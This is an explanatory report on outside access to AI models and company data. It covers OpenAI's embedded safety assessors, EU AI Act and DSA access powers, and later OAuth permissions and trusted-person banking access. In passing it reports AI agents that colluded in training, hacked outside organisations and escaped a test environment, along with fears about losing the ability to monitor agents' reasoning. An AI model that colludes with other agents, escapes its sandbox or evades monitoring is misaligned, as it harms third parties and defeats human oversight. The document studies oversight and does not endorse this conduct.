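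A rule like this makes sense because the engineer may be mistaken or may have seen only part of the training process. A company also can't easily disown a fact it has formally confirmed, so an attestation is more useful than an anonymous remark. But OpenAI has an incentive to attest to reassuring facts and decline to confirm the others.

Apollo's right to report a refusal is meant to discourage that, and its value depends on how much detail Apollo can give. If Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about rewards for obeying other agents, readers can draw an adverse inference, treating an unjustified refusal as evidence against OpenAI. But if Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined one attestation, readers can't tell whether the missing statement was important.

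The August investigators worked under a looser rule than Apollo's. Wijk and colleagues published the researcher's remark that the agents had learned to collaborate in training, attributed it to "one researcher" and said they hadn't investigated it. OpenAI could have redacted the remark but did not. Apollo's terms would have required an attestation or independent proof for the same sentence.

### The promise of employee-level access

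Critics compared the November terms with Altman's promise in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that conversations with staff help outside researchers find their blind spots. She also found it absurd to call someone an employee if they could discuss company business only with approved colleagues.

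Slack access would raise difficulties because staff also use workplace messages for personal matters and unrelated projects. OpenAI could avoid many of these problems by opening only the channels where staff discuss the training run under review. Those discussions could be especially useful for Apollo's third claim, because an engineer might mention odd behaviour to a colleague long before anyone files a report.

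OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that it will share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for assessing important safety claims.

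The lack of an agreed standard, which Anthropic also noted in September, explains why companies offer different things, but Altman had already said what OpenAI would offer. In October METR had published its view that outsiders running experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic had made that kind of arrangement with METR a month before OpenAI's announcement, so the promise was at least feasible for a company in a similar business.

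Ahmad's point also has some merit. Checkpoints from a company's largest training run could show when a kind of misbehaviour first appeared, which tests on the finished model can't. An assessor with a specific question may learn more from those checkpoints than from a general login, though a general login is better for finding problems that nobody has thought to ask about.

Mowshowitz argues that people should welcome the programme because no one forced OpenAI to start it and the partners are credible, but he says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI linked the agreements to its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies had signed in late September. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but he takes the announcement's failure to mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge as a sign that OpenAI may be retreating from it. He hopes the pilot will lead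 to broader access. Mother Jones is harsher, and treats OpenAI's control over the inquiry as incompatible with real independence. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but most of the restrictions the magazine lists come from statements by OpenAI and the assessors.

OpenAI's assurance that access will deepen would be easier to judge if the company had said when. For example, it could publish its conditions for giving Apollo a wider choice of staff after the four months.

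### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks before it announced the agreements. It confirmed the dismissals on 1 October, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Its report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited people familiar with the matter who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

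Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR had been his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

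According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, saying Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang thought the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

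OpenAI denied this. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it generally keeps employment matters private. They also said the company remained committed to embedded assessors and was finalising the contracts.

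The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Mowshowitz writes that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, but few of them can have known what the investigation found. The two sides could both be sincere, because an employee whose job is to explain an incident to investigators may share something he thinks the job covers when the security team thinks it doesn't. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but that has not happened, since METR was among the four assessors in November.

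Whoever is right, the dismissals can make outside access less useful. The August investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they relied on staff to explain how the company had put the data together and to suggest what else to ask for. About five weeks after they published, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who had been their main technical contact. An employee who saw that happen and doesn't know what Korbak is supposed to have done wrong has good reason to say as little as possible to the next assessor. That assessor would have the same login and contract but would miss some of the most useful information.

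A list of approved contacts could reduce this danger as well as add to it. An employee on the list can show that the company wanted the conversation, which is some protection against a later accusation of talking to outsiders without permission. The protection would be much stronger if the list also included the subjects each employee may discuss, and if OpenAI had to give both the employee and the assessor a written reason before removing anyone. Apollo could then publish that OpenAI had removed a contact halfway through the four months.

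## Access required by law: the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act

METR and Apollo Research can study OpenAI's models from the inside because OpenAI agreed to it, and OpenAI could withdraw its consent. Two EU laws can compel companies to provide some kinds of access. The AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, order a company to open a model to evaluators the Commission appoints. The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines. A company that refused would break the law and could face a heavy fine.

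### Documents first, then the model

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces these rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as designed to escalate step by step.

The AI Office can begin by requesting documents. Under *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission may ask a company for the technical documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information necessary to judge whether it is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what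 they send.

Written questions can miss things nobody thought to ask about, so *Article 92*, also published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office may do this if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models), particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can investigate systemic risk without first finding the documents inadequate, so the sequence is less strict than Lawfare's description suggests.

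For either purpose, the Commission may request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons, set a deadline, and state the fines for refusal.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the maximum fine for breaches such as poor safeguards at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the Act sets the same ceiling for refusing access. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that comes to €600 million.

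A company might still prefer the fine if access would expose something worse. In urgent cases, the Commission can make the stronger threat of temporarily keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. To do this, it needs preliminary evidence that the company broke the law, and there must be a risk of serious damage, for example to people's health or safety. Refusing access to the model would probably not be enough by itself.

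### What an order can cover

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, an access order may cover the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may be able to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, which would seem to allow the experiments on activations that Apollo Research wants. An order may even include every level of access that the company's own employees have, which is at least as much as the top level of Charnock and colleagues' scale.

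The regulation also includes safeguards against complying in name only. The company may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the order may set minimum speeds so that the company can't offer a connection too slow to use. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep the tests secret.

The list does not include conversations with staff. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a company about its tests and safeguards, but the company will presumably decide who attends. Having desks at Anthropic may therefore give METR a better chance than a legal order would of hearing about a problem that nobody has written down. The AI Office's whistleblower tool could bring in some of the same information from people willing to take the risk.

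### Experts whom the company doesn't choose

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list, or pick members of the scientific panel directly. This follows the main lesson from Gujarat, because the inspected company neither chooses the evaluator nor pays for a favourable result.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. It also has to consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before, presumably because an expert can become dependent on a regulator too. Under the regulation, a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. That flexibility may be necessary, since the most experienced evaluators, including METR and Apollo, already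 have agreements with the companies they would inspect.

Under these rules, a company that dislikes how an evaluation is going can't stop it or dismiss the expert. The company can object in writing to the expert, but only the Commission can end the appointment, and only on three grounds: a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, the expert fails to protect confidential information, or the company's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

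In return for this protection, the experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the regulation gives them no right to publish their own report. METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic, while an expert who works for the Commission reports to the Commission and relies on it to act. This arrangement resembles bank supervision more than Anthropic's does, in both legal force and secrecy.

If the Commission opens proceedings for a fine, the rules on secrets become more favourable to disclosure. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and to describe each redaction in terms that others may read. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The company therefore has to write the kind of descriptions that METR struggled to write for Anthropic's redactions.

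### Questions, so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

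Euronews reported in October, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. Constantin was summarising the Euronews report and did not verify it independently.

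The Commission sent the two companies more questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Portuguese journalists that companies had filed the incident reports the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the Commission always starts with requests for information and could then open investigations, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. She didn't mention any order for access to a model.

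METR and Redwood Research published their account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, more than two months before those November questions, so voluntary access was faster in this case. But OpenAI had agreed to only a narrow investigation, whereas the Commission can ask about any incident relevant to compliance and put the same questions to every company the Act covers.

The AI Act may not cover all the models that matter. It exempts testing and research done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think it doesn't apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were being tested at the time. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the Act does apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

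That reading would let the Commission investigate an escape after it happened, but it would do little for an evaluator who wants to examine an unreleased model before anything goes wrong. METR's access at Anthropic and its agreement to inspect checkpoints at OpenAI cover unreleased models, so for now the companies' consent may give an evaluator access that the law can't.

### What the Code of Practice leaves to the companies

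Orders under Article 92 are exceptional. Companies releasing a model can ordinarily show that they comply with the Act by following its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

Under the Code, companies should have qualified outsiders evaluate any model that poses systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

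Under the Code, companies should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to its chain of thought and to a version with the fewest safety measures. Companies should publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing and publication.

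These protections are useful, but the company still picks the evaluator and usually decides what "appropriate" access means. Charnock and colleagues' access levels attempt to define the term independently of the company. The Commission could settle its meaning more firmly by telling companies which arrangements it considers inadequate. It already has material to start with, since its August requests asked companies how they use outside evaluators.

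The AI Act requires companies to evaluate very capable models, but the detailed commitment to use outside testers comes from the Code, which companies may decline to sign. Virkkunen described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself, which is more definite than the Act's text. Mätzler points out that companies that don't sign can comply in another way. Such a company could argue that its own staff did the testing well enough, and the Commission would have to decide whether to dispute this.

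### Internal data from online platforms

The Digital Services Act has a more detailed scheme. Researchers used to depend on whatever data social networks volunteered, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. Article 40 gives them two routes to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. One covers data that is already publicly accessible, such as posts. The other opens internal data to "vetted researchers", whom a national authority has approved for a specific project on systemic risks in the EU or on measures to reduce them.

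The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, gives examples of revealing internal data, including what individual users saw, how the platform personalised its recommendations, the results of experiments on new features, and records of changes to content moderation.

Researchers can't ask for data they don't know about, so each platform has to publish a catalogue of the data it holds. The platform also suggests conditions of access for each kind of data, with stricter conditions for more sensitive data. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers may request data it leaves out. An AI company could publish a similar catalogue of its logs, test results and model checkpoints without revealing their contents. Such a catalogue would have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

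### An application for TikTok data

A team of researchers requested data from TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and described what happened in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). They applied through the Dutch Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the DSA, but the decision belonged to the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, because TikTok has its European base in Ireland.

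Applicants must meet seven conditions. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and be able to keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the requested data, that they will use it to study the risks the Digital Services Act covers, and that they will publish their results free of charge. The rules for the AI Act's experts have no similar publication requirement.

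Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after roughly the 80 working days that the rules allow. By the team's account, it failed on five of the seven conditions. The regulator found too little evidence, for instance, that the team was independent of commercial interests and had adequate security. Two members of the team had earlier taken part in a pilot project on implementing Article 40, so the application probably didn't fail because they were unfamiliar with the law. Either the standard is very high or the coordinators hadn't made clear what proof they wanted. This is only one application, made on the first possible day, and later applicants may find the process easier.

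The team's request ended there, and TikTok never had to answer it. If the coordinator had approved it, a "reasoned request" would have followed, obliging TikTok to provide the data and setting the start date, end date and conditions of access. The coordinator publishes a summary of each request, so researchers can see what data others have already obtained.

### Matching the conditions to the data

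Under the DSA, the coordinator sets the conditions of access for each project rather than choosing from numbered levels. It considers how sensitive the data are, what security the researchers have, and the platform's interest in protecting its trade secrets. The conditions must also allow the researchers to achieve their goals.

The platform might send less sensitive material, such as a log of changes to moderation rules, through a suitable interface for researchers to store themselves. More sensitive data can stay in a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse it without taking a copy away. The viewing histories of individual teenagers, for example, would belong there.

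The operator of such an environment must give each researcher a separate identity, limit them to the approved data, log their access, and supply enough computing power for the project. Without the computing requirement, a platform could provide an enormous dataset on a machine too weak to analyse it. Platforms may not add their own rules on storing data or restrict standard analytical tools unless the request specifies these limits.

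### The platform's objections

A platform that receives a request can ask the coordinator to change it on the grounds that the platform doesn't have access to the data, perhaps because of encryption, or that providing the data would create a significant vulnerability in its security or its protection of confidential information. The platform must also propose an alternative. Commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusing access, though they can justify changing how the platform provides it.

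The coordinator then considers whether the platform has substantiated the danger, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the existing conditions already deal with it. If the platform disagrees with the decision, it can pay for mediation, but the coordinator may decline to take part. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands, and the platform can still go to court.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
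|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Platform and coordinator | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | Platform and coordinator | 40 working days |

If everyone used all the time available, these steps would take nearly eight months, even without an extension or a lawsuit. A study of last year's election might still be useful after that long, but an evaluation of an AI model often wouldn't be, because the company may have replaced the model by then.

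### Who can end access

Access normally ends on the date given in the request. Before then, only the coordinator that approved the researchers may formally end it. The coordinator must investigate, find that the researchers no longer meet the conditions, and let them respond before it decides. The platform may pass on evidence, such as that a researcher has left data unprotected or taken a job with a competitor, but it can't revoke access itself. The Irish law firm Matheson notes that access can be withdrawn at any time.

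A platform could still switch off the connection, but it would be in breach of the request. It also has to tell the coordinator within three working days whenever access ends. METR has no such authority to turn to if Anthropic ends its access.

The DSA protects researchers from the platform but not from a coordinator's mistakes. It does require the coordinator to hear them before ending their access. An evaluator can't count on such a hearing when a company suspends an account, citing only security concerns.

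### A slow start

The scheme has produced little visible access so far. On 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, the Commission and several coordinators met the platforms to prepare for the first data requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

Ireland is a bottleneck because its coordinator was responsible for 15 of the 25 platforms and search engines that the Act covered in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025). The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran notes that 103 of the 116 researchers who answered the survey planned to apply in the first year, and expected to make 602 requests in total. Oversight of AI could easily run into the same problem, since a few companies train the most capable models and few people are qualified to evaluate those models.

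A company can obstruct access to public data without refusing it outright. The Commission found that X, formerly Twitter, had set restrictive rules on who could apply, delayed its reviews, imposed tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting data automatically. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the DSA's rules on access to public data had applied since 2023, and X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan to fix these problems. A legal right to data can therefore take years to become useful if the company resists. Still, researchers had someone to complain to, and the regulator eventually ruled against X.

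### Promises and state laws in the United States

The United States has no federal law like Article 92. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but it would not face a fine under the Accord.

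Some states have gone further. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, though it doesn't require them to use any. Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond the Accord by making audits a legal duty from 2028, but a duty to have an audit doesn't guarantee a right to see the evidence. Compulsory audits can also be unreliable, as Gujarat's were. How much the Illinois audits reveal will depend heavily on who appoints the auditors and what happens when a company withholds information.

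The closest American counterpart to Article 92 is still a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over material such as code, training data and weights on request. Developers that didn't comply could not deploy their systems and would face daily fines.

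### Leaks and rigid rules

Companies have a serious objection to legally required access. A regulator that can demand a model's weights creates another place they could be stolen from, and the company can't choose who handles them. Fixed rules may also become outdated. An official could insist on a type of access that reveals little to evaluators and overlook a new technique that would reveal much more.

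The DSA handles security risks by changing how a monitor gets access before considering whether to deny it. If copying the weights is too dangerous, an evaluator could work with them on the company's premises. The AI Act's rules allow this, because an order can require access to the weights without requiring a copy. They also require experts to maintain security protocols. But they include no formal equivalent of the DSA's amendment request, which lets a company explain a specific danger and propose a safer method. Adding one, with a deadline of days instead of months, would improve security without giving the company a veto.

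The Commission's power to switch off a company's logging needs particular care. Switching off logging keeps the company from seeing the tests, but it could also prevent the company from noticing that an evaluator is stealing something. An independent custodian could instead keep sealed logs and open them only if someone has grounds to suspect a leak. This would hide the tests from the company while keeping a record of what the evaluator did.

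The AI Act is less rigid than it first appears. It leaves the kind of access to each order, and its list of examples is explicitly non-exhaustive, so the Commission could ask for a technique that nobody had invented in 2026. The drawback of this flexibility is that no evaluator is entitled to any access until the Commission decides to act. The DSA gives researchers the right to apply for access and receive a decision by a deadline. An independent AI evaluator who suspects that a model is dangerous has no such right under the AI Act, and can only take the evidence to the Commission and hope that it issues an order.

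## Bank accounts: permissions for apps and for a trusted person

A bank customer can choose to let someone monitor her own account, whereas EU law gives researchers and experts access to a company's data because a public authority orders it. She might give permission to a budgeting app, or to a sister who has agreed to phone if her spending gets out of hand. Apps are the easier case because engineers have worked out in detail how to limit and revoke their access. A trusted person is a harder case because the customer may be most tempted to end the arrangement just when she needs it.

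### How an app gets in without the password

Budgeting apps used to ask customers for their online banking passwords and log in as them. An app with a customer's password could do anything the customer could do online, and it kept that access until the customer changed the password.

OAuth 2.0 is the standard way to avoid this. As Hardt (2012) explains in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, it lets an outside application obtain limited access to an online service after the owner of the data approves. A draft of its successor, IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), gives the example of a printing service that fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her password. With a bank and a budgeting app, the process goes roughly like this:

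1. The app sends the customer to her bank with a request that identifies the app and lists the scopes it wants, such as reading balances or reading transactions.
2. She logs in with the bank, which shows her a consent screen with the app's name and the access it wants. She accepts or refuses.
3. If she accepts, the bank gives the app a one-time code, which the app exchanges for an access token and usually a refresh token. Tokens are strings of characters that work as passes.
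4. The app attaches the access token to every request for data. The bank's data server refuses anything outside the token's scope, and stops accepting the token when it expires, often within an hour.
5. The app then presents the refresh token to get a new access token. The customer doesn't have to do anything, and the new token can't have a wider scope than she approved.

The app sends the access token with every request, so a thief has many chances to steal it, but a stolen one soon stops working. The refresh token lasts much longer, but the app sends it only to the server that issues tokens.

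### Cancelling a token that still works

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), published a year after OAuth 2.0, added a way for an app to tell the issuing server that it no longer needs a token, for instance because the customer has closed her profile. The server then cancels that token and, where applicable, others from the same grant. Because the app has to send this message, a customer who no longer trusts the app should cancel its access at the bank instead.

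Even a cancellation at the bank may not take effect immediately. Many access tokens contain their scope and expiry time, along with the bank's digital signature. The data server checks the signature and whether the token has expired, without querying another system. This is fast, but it doesn't detect whether the bank has cancelled the token since signing it.

Suppose the bank issues a 60-minute token at noon and the customer cancels at 12:05. The app can't get another token, but the one it has may keep working until 13:00, which is 55 more minutes. In general, a token that lasts L minutes and is t minutes old when the customer cancels can stay usable for:

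lag = L − t

The lag between a customer cancelling an app's access and the app losing it is at most L, the token's lifetime. If customers cancel at random moments, the lag averages L/2, or 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Five-minute tokens would cut the average to two and a half minutes, but an app that stays connected all day would need 288 tokens instead of 24.

The data server can instead check the token with the issuing server every time the app uses it, so a request at 12:06 would fail. This adds a query to each request and requires a decision about what to do when the issuing server is down. Refusing all requests during an outage protects the data but cuts off every legitimate app.

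An hour's lag hardly matters for old transactions, which the app has probably copied already. It matters much more if the app can move money, or if the customer is about to make a payment she doesn't want the app to see.

### Permission in UK open banking

Under open banking, UK banks share a customer's data with outside services when she asks them to. The OAuth scope for this, "accounts", is very broad, and a separate consent record lists the types of data the service may read, such as balances, transactions, regular payments or saved payees. The record can also limit how far back the transactions go and set a date when access ends.

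The customer confirms all this with her bank. The Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), which wrote the UK standards, describes one version of the process in which the bank sends a notification to her phone. The outside service receives its token only after she opens her banking app, usually with a fingerprint or her face, and approves the request. OBIE advises against letting the service collect her username and password and pass them to the bank.

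Until 2022, customers had to log in to their bank again every 90 days to keep an app connected. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, then moved this check to the app. The app must now ask customers every 90 days whether they still want to share their data, and stop collecting it if they don't confirm. Customers no longer need to log in to the bank each time, but the reminder now comes from a company that wants to keep them as users.

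A customer can see and cancel her permissions on the bank's access dashboard, which lists the apps she has connected, or on each app's own consent dashboard. OBIE's *Two-Way Notification of Revocation* (2019) proposed that the bank and the app notify each other, preferably in real time, when a customer cancels with either of them. Without such notice, an app may keep requesting data after she has cancelled at the bank, or the bank may still list an app she dropped weeks ago.

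Dashboards help only customers who know about them, and OBIE names limited awareness as a concern. Customers may not be well informed when they first consent, either. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA, studied how people agree to share their financial data. Over half of participants said they read no terms and conditions, even for services that use this data.

Customers also have a lot to read. Dgen and BEIS (then Britain's business department) point out that a customer must agree to the terms, acknowledge a privacy notice and then consent to share her data, when she thinks she is just buying one product. In open banking, that last consent covers only the transfer of data. Cancelling it stops new data from reaching the app, but data protection law governs what happens to the data the app already has.

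### A trusted person instead of an app

People whose mental health affects their spending often want help from someone they know. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a British charity, has studied this since 2016. Early on, Murray, one of its researchers, asked banks to offer read-only access, alerts about unusual activity, and a way to delegate only some decisions.

The charity's next study, in 2019, involved 465 people with experience of mental health problems. Alpin (2019), in *Making it easier for people to get help from friends to manage*, reports that they were keen to share some but not all of their account information. They also liked the idea of sharing information but not decisions, so that a friend who noticed a problem would have to raise it with them first. Bond, Evans and Holkar (2019), in *A little help from my friends*, recommended spending alerts for a third party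 and "carers' cards", which let a helper pay for things from someone else's account or from money set aside for the purpose.

*If I Needed Someone* (Lees, 2025) reports on the charity's survey of 158 people with mental health problems and 36 who had supported someone, and on a focus group with eight of them. Seventy-one people who had given someone access to their banking, or considered it, answered a question about which kinds of help they would like. Help with a limited task was the most popular, with 79% interested in having someone speak to the bank for them in specific situations and 72% in having someone make one-off payments in specific situations. About half were interested in a separate card for the helper or in letting the helper see their statements. Fewer than half wanted someone to set spending limits or review transactions before they went through, and only 20% wanted someone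 who could block their spending.

These 71 people had volunteered for the charity's research and don't represent everyone with a mental health problem. Still, their answers fit what people told the charity in 2019.

Banks offer much less. Lees checked the websites of 18 banks and building societies and found that seven offered carers' cards, three could notify a trusted person, and one gave a trusted person partial access and control. Some banks may offer more than they advertise, since experts told the charity that some kinds of help exist only "behind the scenes".

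The main official alternatives are a power of attorney, which is a legal document that appoints someone to make decisions, and a third-party mandate, which is an agreement with one bank. Barros Pena, Kursar and colleagues (2021), in *Pick Someone Who Can Kick Your Ass*, sort these and other arrangements by two things, how much the helper can see and how much the helper can spend:

| | Helper can't spend | Helper can spend |
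|---|---|---|
| Helper sees little | An alert with no details | Carers' card; borrowed card and PIN |
| Helper sees most things | Read-only online banking | Power of attorney; third-party mandate; shared online login |

Both official options are in the bottom right corner, whereas the people Alpin describes mostly wanted something on the left.

### Ninety days of alerts

Barros Pena and colleagues tested Toucan, a phone app that used open banking to check the user's account up to four times a day. It could send a text message when the balance fell below a chosen amount, when a day's spending went above a chosen amount, or when the user withdrew a lot of cash. The user could name one "ally" to receive some or all of these alerts. The ally's message only suggested getting in touch with the user, without giving any amounts or saying what had happened.

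Fourteen people with mental health conditions used the app for 90 days in 2019. They kept diaries and gave interviews, and eight of their allies gave interviews too. Thirteen users set up an ally. The fourteenth had chosen her professional care workers, but their employer didn't allow them to contact her by mobile phone.

Seven users shared all three alerts, and the others were more selective. One woman often bought things online at three in the morning when she was unwell, so she shared her spending alert. She kept her low-balance alert private because she was usually short of money and could deal with that herself. Another user hadn't told her mother about her credit cards, and shared only a balance alert from which her mother would learn nothing new. One man, who had recently met his partner, first shared an alert he thought irrelevant, then more revealing ones as he came to trust her.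 A bank designing a standard set of permissions would have had trouble anticipating these choices.

Users liked keeping the details private, and many allies were glad not to know them. But some allies found it hard to help without them. One received five alerts and couldn't tell whether they were all for ordinary bills. Another suggested green, amber and red warnings, which would show how serious the spending was without revealing what it was for. Several users said they were willing to share more, such as the amount or the type of shop.

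Barros Pena and colleagues reported that users and allies talked about money more often and with less stigma. The trial had no comparison group, and the researchers did not look at financial data, so it can't show whether the alerts changed how much people spent. Kursar, the second author, had founded the company that made Toucan. The volunteers came from the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, and two of its staff were also authors, so the trial and the charity's reports are not fully independent.

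### Do coarse permissions lead people to share PINs?

Barros Pena and colleagues call the official options "essentially binary" and argue that this is one reason people hand over their cards and PINs instead. If they are right, a bank that refuses to offer limited access for fear of fraud may lead some customers to give others full access without the bank's knowledge.

This sharing is well documented. In a national poll reported by Alpin, 43% of people who had ever had a mental health problem had lent somebody a payment card, and 20% had let another person into their online banking. Lees used the FCA's large 2022 national survey and found that 22% of people with mental health problems had shared a PIN or an online login. The two surveys asked different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that sharing has declined. In the charity's own 2025 survey, 65% of those who had let someone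 into their banking had done so without formal authorisation.

When Lees asked why, people mainly said that the official options hand over too much control, which supports the argument, and that they are too hard to set up. People described repeated visits to a branch, staff who didn't know the process, and forms they couldn't face while ill. Registering a lasting power of attorney also cost £82. Limited permissions would probably go unused too if they were as hard to set up.

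The law sometimes allows finer limits than the bank's computers do. A power of attorney can limit the helper to withdrawing £1,000 a month, but many online banking and card systems can't enforce such a limit, so the helper has to do everything in a branch. Someone who follows the principle of least privilege therefore gets a less useful arrangement.

The best evidence against the argument is that people share PINs even when nobody needs care. Barros Pena and colleagues cite a study of Saudi households in which 25 of 29 participants had shared cards and PINs with their families, and Australian research in which couples shared banking passwords because they thought of all their money as joint. A carers' card would not obviously change these habits.

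A better test would be to measure PIN sharing before and after a bank introduces finer permissions. The NatWest group could have provided one, because it introduced carers' cards during the pandemic and later withdrew them. But Lees could not establish how many people have taken up the new tools at any bank, let alone whether they stopped sharing PINs. Coarse permissions probably lead some people to share PINs, especially those who worry about losing control, but nobody has shown how many.

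The consequences of sharing a PIN are much clearer. The helper can withdraw whatever the card allows, the access has no expiry date, and the bank's records can't distinguish the helper from the customer. Sharing credentials also breaks the bank's terms and, according to Barros Pena and colleagues, the customer loses her protection against fraud. Honest helpers are at risk too. If a relative accuses them of theft, they can't easily prove which withdrawals were theirs, as they could with a separate card.

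### Cancelling in the middle of a crisis

Toucan's users could remove their ally at any time. This protects a user whose ally betrays her trust, but it also lets someone in a manic episode remove the one person watching. She can also keep the ally but raise the threshold for a spending alert from, say, £100 to £5,000. The alerts then stop, and the ally may assume that all is well. One user and his sister pointed this out, as did another user, who said she hadn't done it herself but felt strongly that it was too easy.

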